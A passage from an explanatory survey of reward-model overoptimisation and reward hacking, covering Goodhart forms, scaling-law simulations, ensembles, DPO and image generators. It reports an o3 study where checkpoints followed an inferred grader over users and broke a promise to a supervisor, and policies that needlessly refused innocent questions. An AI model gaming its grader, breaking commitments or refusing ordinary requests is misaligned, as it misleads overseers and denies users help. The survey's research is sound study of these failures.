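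The *extremal* form arises when optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

Suppose, for example, that a reward model was trained on answers of 100 to 200 words, and that quality rose from 7 points to 12 over that range. The reward model has fitted a straight line, which adds 5 points per extra 100 words. True quality follows 8L − L², where L is the length in hundreds of words, so it peaks at 16 points at 400 words and then falls. The reward model gives a 400-word answer 22 points and an 800-word answer 42, but the 800-word answer is really worth 0, less than the shortest answer in the training data. A policy trained to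 maximise this score would go past 400 words, and its score would keep rising while true quality fell.

Gao and colleagues also use length as their example and report that optimised policies sometimes wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. They expect the extremal form to explain most of the decline in true scores in their simulations.

In the *causal* form, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, well-informed writers may write answers that are both longer and better, so a reward model learns to reward length. If the policy then adds words but no information, the score rises while quality stays the same, or falls if readers dislike padding. According to Garrabrant's blog post, this form disappears when one only selects among naturally occurring cases and does not intervene to change the feature. On that view, best-of-n should be less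 exposed to this problem than reinforcement learning. It picks among answers the policy would have written anyway, so a long answer is still likely to be informative, whereas reinforcement learning can teach the policy to pad.

### Policies that respond to their grader

The *adversarial* form requires an agent that exploits the measure to reach a goal of its own. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this. More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

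A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the team fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which OpenAI's code grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. If each copy adopts the style that the grader rewards in that copy's documents, the model is following the grader over the users.

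The tests covered four checkpoints of a single o3 reinforcement-learning run without safety training, using three neutral style choices and 14 coding evaluations. On average, later checkpoints followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents put two of those three in conflict instead, the results changed comparatively little over the run. The trend toward the grader was strong on two of the four main evaluations, but weaker and mixed on the other two.

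In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%. An accompanying blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a late checkpoint that had to give a user a random odd number. The model answered 4 when a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers.

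The team checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users was measured as slightly favouring the grader on three of four evaluations. The team suspect that the training had only partly worked, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

The graders in the documents scored code, and the experiment did not measure how far any reported score was inflated, so it is not evidence that chatbots trained with RLHF deliberately tailor their answers to their reward models. It does cast doubt on the usual remedy, a held-out scorer, because a policy that adapts to whichever grader it infers is in use might score well on the held-out scorer too. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about alignment evaluations, where a reward-seeking model could score highly without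 being aligned.

### When a proxy gain does carry over

The strictest guarantee would be that raising the proxy score can never lower true quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if it and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. They prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value.

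A reward model can fail this standard even if it ranks every individual response correctly. Suppose three responses have true values of 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. A policy that always gives the middle response has a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 1.5. A policy that gives the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time has a true value of 1.2 and a proxy score of 1.2. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy score but lowers the true value.

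Considering only policies with nearly the best possible proxy score does not make a useful unhackable proxy possible. Skalse and colleagues show that one always exists, however, for a finite list of policies. A paper that compares five finished systems has a finite list, so its reward model may well rank them correctly, but checking this would require the true ranking. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition of unhackability arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking.

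Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask for less, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also notes. They count a policy as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it with a lower true reward than the starting policy, so a gain that shrinks by half is not hacking. They assume that the proxy has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward on the starting policy's outputs. For any policy that produces only outputs the starting policy could have produced, they prove that

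true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

with each gain in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores. The last term contains the χ² divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. It is the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1 over the new policy's responses, so it penalises responses that were once very unlikely far more heavily than the KL divergence does.

For the reward model in the first example, r is 0.71. Best-of-4 raises its score by 1.03 standard deviations with a χ² divergence of 1.29, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.32. With normal errors, the true gain is 0.73. For best-of-16, the χ² divergence is 7.26 and the guarantee drops to −0.20, so a small loss is possible. The guarantee is negative from n = 13 onwards. The formula is pessimistic because it allows for the most damaging errors compatible with the correlation, but the example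 shows why a reward model's accuracy before optimisation is not enough to establish that a policy has improved after moving far from its starting point. Theory specific to best-of-n also requires the starting policy to give good answers often enough for sampling to find them.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested penalties on a language model, using a large reward model to provide the "true" score and a small one as the proxy. Training without a penalty cut the true score from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a χ² penalty to 16.94. Both gains are at the best strength for each penalty, and finding that strength required the true score, which developers do not have.

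### Why theory cannot give the size of the gap

Predicting how much of a published gain is real requires knowing how large the reward model's errors are, how heavy their tails are, and how they depend on quality and on features such as length. Ordinary results tables do not contain this information. Even in simulations, Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to the true score but found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is also needed to predict the gap between the two.

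Even in the simplest model, adding a held-out scorer doesn't determine the true gain. Suppose that best-of-16 gains 1.77 standard deviations under the proxy and 1.32 under a held-out scorer, and that the two scorers have a correlation of 0.75 on ordinary responses. These figures are compatible with different true gains, depending on the scorers' errors. If the errors are independent, each has one third the variance of quality, and the true gain is 1.53 standard deviations. If each has the same variance as quality and their correlation is 0.5, the true gain is 1.25. If each has four times the variance of quality and their correlation is 0.69, the true gain is 0.79.

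## Simulations in which the true reward is known

Theory cannot supply the size of a reward model's errors, so researchers have measured it in simulations where the scores of a "gold" reward model count as the truth. They train a weaker reward model to imitate the gold model and use it as the proxy that the alignment method optimises. Both models score every output, so the researchers can see how much of a rise in the proxy score is a real improvement. Using human raters instead would cost far more, because fitting a curve takes many measurements, each requiring many judgements.

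Gao and colleagues designed the standard version of this experiment at OpenAI in 2022. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites it for the lesson that a high reward-model score is not enough to show that a system is good.

### How the experiment works

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained with RLHF to follow instructions. A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always choosing the response it scored higher. The labels did not include the difference in scores. Gao and colleagues set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

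The team then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores. They left the KL penalty out of most PPO runs. To make the scores comparable, they set the starting policy's average score to zero under every reward model, scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, and rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's confidence on validation pairs. As optimisation continued, the gold score typically rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

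### Two formulas for the true score

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, they took the divergence to equal its upper bound, log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold score, R, then fitted two simple formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β · log d)

The coefficient α determines the rise in true quality, and β determines the decline. The team found both formulas by trial and error, and the second cannot hold near the start because its slope there is infinite.

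For best-of-n with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, true quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats and an n of about 1,400. The gain at that point is α²/(4β), or 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. The last two columns of the table assume that the proxy score keeps climbing at its initial rate, so that its gain is αd. This is a simplification, because Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores were only roughly linear in d.

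| n | KL (nats) | d | True gain | Proxy gain | Share of proxy gain that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 73% |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 50% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 3.16 | 37% |

At the peak, the true gain is half the proxy gain, whatever the values of α and β. Even a team that stopped optimising there would therefore report twice the true improvement if it reported the proxy gain. The true gain would be a smaller share of the proxy gain if the proxy score rose at a rate above α from the outset, as it does when optimisation also selects for errors that happen to raise the score.

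Best-of-n is unlikely to make outputs worse than they were before optimization. In this example, the true gain reaches zero only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further because it doesn't need exponentially more samples for each extra nat. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, again chosen only for illustration, the true gain under its formula peaks at a d of about 7.4, or 55 nats, and falls to zero at about 400 nats.

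In the experiments, too, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't indicate the same amount of optimisation for the two methods. They look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger proxy gain to achieve the same gain in gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

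Gao and colleagues also tested the best-of-n formula beyond the range of data they used to choose it. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the gold scores followed the predicted curve.

### What changes the size of the gap

Larger proxies gave better true scores and less overoptimisation. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, and only β changed with size. The team could therefore predict the highest true score achievable with a proxy of a given size.

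More training data helped too, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons didn't help. A single pass over 2,000 comparisons gave an average validation loss of 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. (Guessing gives 0.693.)

The policy's size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher true score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between its proxy and true scores was also nearly the same. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

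In these runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so adding a KL penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training early. But the penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence. A plot of proxy reward against KL divergence would therefore have favoured the penalised method, even though its gold score was not measurably better. Controlling for KL divergence makes a comparison between optimisers fairer, but it does not guarantee that the method with the higher proxy score produces better outputs. Gao and colleagues caution that the result for the KL penalty may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

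### Noisy labels and ensembles

The gold model's labels in this experiment were always consistent, whereas human labellers often disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with public models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and, in one version, flipped 25% of the labels. Their policy and proxies came from Pythia, a family of open language models. Their 7-billion-parameter gold model came from AlpacaFarm, a public testbed for training methods that learn from human feedback.

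"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" (Coste et al., 2023) reproduced the main pattern, but overoptimisation in best-of-n was hard to see with clean labels, even with n as high as 12,500. It was much clearer with noisy labels. Simulations with perfectly consistent labels may therefore understate the problem for reward models trained on human labels.

Coste and colleagues then tried to prevent overoptimisation by training five proxies instead of one. They tested three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement,

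score = mean − λ · variance,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. An average is still vulnerable if one proxy wildly overrates a response. Taking the lowest score avoids this as long as at least one of the five does not overrate it.

For best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single proxy. These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero lies. On the same prompt, the gold model scored the disagreement-penalised ensemble's output higher than a single proxy's 57% of the time with clean labels and 58% with noisy ones, so the improvement is real but smaller than "75%" suggests. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the ensemble's output scored higher 74% of the time.

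Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final true score.

All five proxies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data, so such an ensemble cannot detect mistakes that all its members share. Later results were less favourable. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that an ensemble did not prevent overoptimisation when each member made only one pass over its training data, and that at least three passes were necessary. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*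 found that taking the ensemble's lowest score still led to overoptimisation in an AlpacaFarm experiment with a different gold model.

### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it seems to avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

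The win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting points. When the constraint was weak, quality often peaked a quarter of the way through the training data and then declined. The smallest model did worst, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation when trained with IPO. Penalising length did not solve the overoptimisation problem.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, like the one for best-of-n, fitted about as well as their formula. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow one particular formula. *RePO* (2025) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits a method with no starting policy to measure distance from, if the policy's average reward margin between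 winning and losing responses replaces d.

These studies are only partly simulated, because people labelled the summaries and GPT-4 only graded the results. GPT-4's grades could be wrong, whereas a gold model's scores are the true reward by definition. Rafailov and colleagues used only 256 posts for each evaluation, so a single win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. But the same hump appeared across many training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

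They attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. In the data, A beats B once, B beats A once, and C never appears. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. That could be 50% each, or almost zero each with nearly all the probability on C. The loss therefore doesn't prevent training from moving probability to answers that nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to such answers.

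### Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

A proxy makes more mistakes as the policy moves away from the responses it learned from, so developers often collect new comparisons and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each stage, the true gain becomes

R(d) = d(α − β · log d + β · log k).

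In the reinforcement-learning example above, four stages would raise the true gain at d = 7.4 from 0.74 to 1.76. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add across stages. Under it, the stages do not change the part of the gap that comes from selecting lucky errors.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated rounds of training, using AlpacaFarm's gold model and a Pythia policy with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, they used the gold model to label pairs of responses from the latest policy, trained a new proxy on the labels, and optimised the policy against that proxy with PPO. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains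 began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Part of the advantage came from having more data, since the fourth proxy had four times as many comparisons as the first. But proxies trained only on the latest round's comparisons still beat the first-round proxy, so comparing the optimised policy's own responses helps even when the amount of data stays the same.

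The most reliable approach was to return to the original policy at the start of each round. Policies that continued from the previous round recovered poorly from early overoptimisation, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The best version of the procedure therefore used the extra rounds to train a better proxy and then optimised the original policy afresh, whereas Gao and colleagues' calculation had assumed that the gain would build up in stages. If a paper's reward model was trained only once, it is comparable to the proxy in the first round, when the proxy score was least trustworthy.

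### Does high accuracy make a reward model trustworthy?

A team might defend its results by citing its reward model's high accuracy on a public benchmark, which measures how often the model scores the better of two responses higher. The team might argue that if the model is right 90% of the time, a large rise in the scores it gives must mostly reflect real improvement.

This defence works in the simple model described earlier, with independent, normally distributed errors. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, show that accuracy then determines how much of a proxy gain is real. If a is the accuracy on random pairs of responses,

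real share = sin²(π(a − ½)).

An accuracy of 70% gives a real share of 35%, 80% gives 65%, and 90% gives 90%.

Wen and colleagues tested whether accuracy is as informative in practice. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different fraction of the training labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which made 90 pairs. They then optimised a policy against every proxy, using best-of-1,280 and PPO, and compared the policy's true gain with the gain from optimising against the gold model directly.

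More accurate proxies tended to produce better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. But proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different true gains. The true score hardly fell under any proxy when one of the reward models served as gold, but it fell noticeably under almost all of them when another did. Both groups included proxy-gold pairs with similar accuracy, so a developer could not have predicted the outcome from accuracy alone.

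Testing reward models on five responses per prompt instead of two made the test only slightly more predictive, raising the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The link with accuracy was also much weaker among reward models trained on different amounts of the data than among models of different sizes trained on the same data. Published reward models usually differ in both size and amount of training data.

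Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss resist optimisation equally well, but Coste and colleagues found a counterexample among their five proxies, where the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise while others with lower losses did. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of a policy's implicit reward had no clear relationship with its win rate among models of the same size.

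Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where a correct final answer could serve as the truth. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to both the true and the proxy scores and defined the degree of overoptimisation, γ, as

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true curve).

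A γ of zero means the proxy score tracks the true reward perfectly. In the best-of-n example above, γ is 0.5 if the curves stop at the peak.

The team then tested 16 ways of building an accuracy benchmark. One followed the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark that pairs correct solutions written by people with incorrect ones from GPT-4. Scores from this design explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in γ. Scores from a design that compared three correct and three incorrect solutions, all from various language models, explained 84% to 94%.

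The RewardBench design may fail because human and model solutions are easy to tell apart without checking the mathematics. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while the language model's step-by-step solutions averaged 407. A reward model could score well by recognising the style of the human solutions, but that would not help it choose between 1,000 solutions from the same policy.

The findings mean that an accuracy figure can be informative, but only if the benchmark's responses resemble those the optimiser will choose between. Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark solely to predict γ, because the designs that predicted γ best were worse at predicting how well policies performed after PPO than some designs with a weaker link to γ.

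γ itself predicted performance well, but part of that result is circular. Kim and colleagues calculated γ from best-of-n results on a set of 500 problems and then used it to predict best-of-64 results on the same problems. The stronger evidence is that γ also predicted results on a separate set of exam questions and after PPO, where it explained over 70% of the variation.

Benchmark developers recognise the problem. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) write in *RewardBench 2* that reward models have improved more on benchmarks than in their usefulness for training. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* instead compares nine reward models by how people vote on the policies trained with them.

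### Limits of a simulated truth

A gold model is still a reward model, and it makes mistakes. One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, the proxy picked the correct answer, a sponge, which the gold model scored 0.48. From 100, the proxy picked a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, as expected from overoptimisation. From 30,000, however, the proxy picked a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The simulation counts the pothole as the better answer because it defines the gold score as the true reward.

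The gold model is also least reliable on the outputs of heavily optimised policies, where its accuracy matters most to the experiment. It learned from fairly ordinary responses, so its scores for these strange outputs are extrapolations, as the proxy's are. Coste and colleagues asked their policies for the nearest airport to Seattle. A policy trained against a single proxy named the right airport, then repeated that it was a major hub until it ran out of space. The researchers judged the ensemble policies' answers to be much better, but two of those answers put the same airport 43 and 70 miles away, when it is about 14 miles from the city centre.

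Simulations probably understate the gap between proxy and gold scores when the models are related. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, and a related model may be easier for a proxy to imitate than people are. They list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not transfer. Coste and colleagues used a gold model from a different family, Llama, and its score also rose and then fell, so the pattern is not peculiar to GPT-3. The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on choices such as how small to make the proxy and how many labels to flip.

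The policies were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters in every experiment that measured a full curve. Gao and colleagues advise against extrapolating their formulas to systems that could deliberately manipulate a reward model.

Finally, the simulations leave out any difference between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. If a gold model had also scored this as a successful grasp, the experiment would have counted it as a true gain.

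## Re-scoring with reward models and judges that were not optimised

Outside a simulation, the closest practical substitute for a gold reward model is a held-out reward model. Anthropic used one to check an early chatbot in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised policies against one model and used the other only as a check.

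Early in training, the optimised reward model and the held-out one gave the policy similar scores. As the scores rose, the held-out model's score lagged behind. Bai and colleagues interpreted this gap as a sign that a reward model becomes easier to exploit at high scores. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

A split like this exposes mistakes that depend on which comparisons a reward model was trained on. If the better answer happens to open with a compliment more often in one half of the data, only the reward model trained on that half may learn to reward compliments. Biases that the labellers share appear in both halves, so the split can't reveal them. The gap between the two scores is therefore best treated as a minimum for how much the optimised score overstates the gain. Each reward model is also worse because it is trained on only half the data.

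### Same data, different random seed

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of reward models on the same data, varying only the random seeds, which set a network's initial values and the order of its training examples. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons, but their scores diverged on the outputs of a policy optimised against one of them. Gains measured by that model often did not appear when another model scored the same outputs.

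The comparisons used to train a reward model leave its behaviour on unusual text largely undetermined, so that behaviour varies between training runs. Two reward models can therefore agree closely on a benchmark but disagree about the outputs a paper reports.

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined several reward models into an ensemble. Ensembles worked better than single models, and better still when their members had different seeds in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. Some exploits worked against every ensemble. Policies trained for helpfulness formatted more and more answers as lists, policies trained to summarise Reddit posts copied more of the original text, and policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. All the members had learned to overrate these habits, so neither the average nor the lowest of their scores revealed the problem. Re-scoring the policies with a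 held-out member would also have shown a gain.

### Helpful and harmless answers under new scorers

Recent papers on balancing helpfulness against harmlessness have re-scored their results in this way. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) introduces MAESTRO, which trains one policy to follow any balance specified in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The policy's reward is the weighted sum of a harmlessness score and a helpfulness score, and training concentrates on the weightings where the policy currently performs worst.

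Lee and colleagues compare methods by running each at eleven weightings and plotting average helpfulness against average harmlessness. A curve that lies further out represents better trade-offs, and hypervolume measures the area it encloses. On BeaverTails, a dataset built for safety research, MAESTRO's hypervolume under the training reward models was 10.59, compared with 9.48 for the best rival, Bone Soups, and 6.60 for Rewards-in-Context (RiC).

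Lee and colleagues then scored the same responses with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO's curve was still the outermost on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, while RiC's fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. RiC fine-tunes a policy on text labelled with reward scores, then asks for high scores in the prompt. Lee and colleagues suggest that it therefore learns the quirks of those reward models. The explanation is reasonable, but they also say that RiC "trains well" under the original reward models. On BeaverTails it already had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods compared, so re-scoring made a weak result worse. The held-out scores appear only as plotted curves, so it isn't possible to say what fraction of MAESTRO's lead survived.

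The re-scoring also revealed a fault in the harmlessness reward model used for training. When a prompt gave harmlessness a heavy weight, policies refused innocent questions from HH-RLHF, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals highly and the held-out one scored them poorly. Lee and colleagues point out that the same response gets a positive score from one model and a negative score from the other, but this means little by itself because the zero point is arbitrary. The trend is better evidence, because held-out scores for both harmlessness and helpfulness fell for every method as the weight on harmlessness increased. MAESTRO still outscored its rivals on this dataset even though, over half the range of weightings, every method produced the reverse of the improvement it had been trained to produce.

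Lee and colleagues regard BeaverTails as the cleaner test because its prompts are genuinely harmful, so refusing is correct. But their showcase example from BeaverTails is "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" At the full harmlessness setting, MAESTRO's policy refuses to answer, though at other settings it lists deer, ducks and turkeys. The harmlessness reward model may therefore reward needless refusals on BeaverTails as well as on HH-RLHF. This may also explain part of the conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness that MAESTRO is supposed to manage. On ordinary responses, the two reward models rank a pair the same way only 26% of the time, and a harmlessness score that rewards needless refusals would disagree with a helpfulness score more often than an accurate one would.

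Replacing one reward model with another is not the only option. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, compared reward models with a general-purpose judge. Their method, LARA, scores a response as

r − λ · c,

where r comes from a helpfulness reward model, c comes from a "cost" model that predicts harmfulness, and λ is the price of harm. The team chooses a limit for the average cost, then finds the λ that should just meet it, using 2,000 prompts with 20 sampled responses each. For a Llama policy with three billion parameters and a limit of −4, λ was about 0.6. Best-of-20 sampling then gave an average cost of −4.13, compared with −3.50 when harm had no price. Those costs come from the same cost model that helped choose the responses.

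As an outside check, Chittepu and colleagues scored answers to 1,024 test prompts with Beaver, a public pair of reward and cost models, and had GPT-4o-mini mark them from 1 to 10. According to Beaver, best-of-20 gave very harmful answers at λ = 0 and balanced helpfulness and safety well at 0.6. Raising λ to 2 made the answers less helpful and only slightly safer. GPT-4o-mini's marks for best-of-20 barely changed across the three settings. The benefit of penalising harm therefore appears in Beaver's scores but nearly disappears in GPT-4o-mini's, though both rank Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the policy, as the best method overall.

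Chittepu and colleagues blame the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Across all methods and settings, its marks for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for Beaver's. They infer that GPT-4o-mini marks both qualities from one general impression, and recommend Beaver for measuring the trade-off. But GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness marks rose with λ for three other decoding methods in the same experiment, including two that it marked poorly for helpfulness. It could evidently detect those changes in harmlessness, so the change in the best-of-20 answers may have been small. Beaver's independence is also doubtful, because it comes from the research group that published BeaverTails, the dataset used to train LARA's reward and cost models. People could settle the question by comparing a sample of answers at λ = 0 and λ = 0.6.

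### Images that get worse as their scores rise

Reward exploits are often obvious in images, whereas in text they can be hard to spot without careful reading. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a public image generator, against several rewards. Training against HPSv2, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, led to garish, oversaturated pictures. When they used UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores images, the score rose steadily through training while the pictures grew unnaturally dark.

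They trace the problem partly to GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm they used. GRPO generates a group of images for one prompt and reinforces each in proportion to its *advantage*,

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Two images that score 0.281 and 0.283 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0.1 and 0.9. A difference too small to mean anything can therefore change the policy as much as a large one, and training reinforces a reward model's slight bias towards saturated colour at full strength whenever the images are otherwise alike.

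Pref-GRPO has a vision-language judge compare images in pairs and uses each image's share of wins as its reward. The algorithm still divides these shares by their standard deviation, so a typical update is no smaller than when training on scores. Any benefit must come from more reliable comparisons, from ignoring the margins between scores, or from a better judge. The experiment can't separate these explanations because Pref-GRPO used a different model to judge images than the rival runs did.

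Wang and colleagues checked the policy trained on HPSv2 with three reward models it had not optimised. All three scored it higher than the original generator: PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.62, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34, and an aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20. These scores alone would have given the team grounds to report a success. But the policy did worse than the original generator on UniGenBench, the team's own test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image meets between one and five specific requirements of its prompt. The overall result fell from 61.3% to 58.8%, and the mark for following the requested style dropped most, from 83.9% to 75.2%. On an older test, T2I-CompBench, the overall result fell from 48.2 to 46.8, with large losses in placing objects correctly and showing the right number of them.

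Adding a second reward from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, raised the UniGenBench score to 61.8% and the T2I-CompBench score to 49.2, both slightly above the original generator's. Some of the oversaturation remained.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller generator, Janus-Pro-1B. They trained it on a version of HPS, on an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, or on a model that judges whether the image matches the prompt. Each reward mostly raised scores of its own kind and lowered others. Training on HPS led to vivid pictures with missing or misplaced objects, while training on the detector led to plain, object-centred scenes that scored worse for beauty. Training on both together gave steadier, more moderate improvements,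 but the pictures remained oversaturated.

The paper's results on WISE are more favourable to the original rewards. Every trained policy beat the untrained one on this benchmark, which scores images for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty. The policy trained on HPS improved in realism from 0.355 to 0.452, although Hong and colleagues describe its pictures as unrealistic. Perhaps the untrained policy's pictures were even less realistic, or perhaps WISE gives little weight to the faults the researchers noticed. Either way, only some of the scorers support the case for a reversal.

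A single policy can also improve on one benchmark and get worse on another. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3, a later version of HPS. When prompted for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the trained policy added a person to the scene, and HPSv3 gave the image a high score. On TIIF, a test of how well images follow instructions, the policy improved from 65.3% to 68.8% on short prompts. On UniGenBench++, an expanded UniGenBench, it fell from 61.0% to 58.8%. Even for style, which both tests measure, the short-prompt score rose by 6.7 points on TIIF and fell by 6.4 on UniGenBench++.

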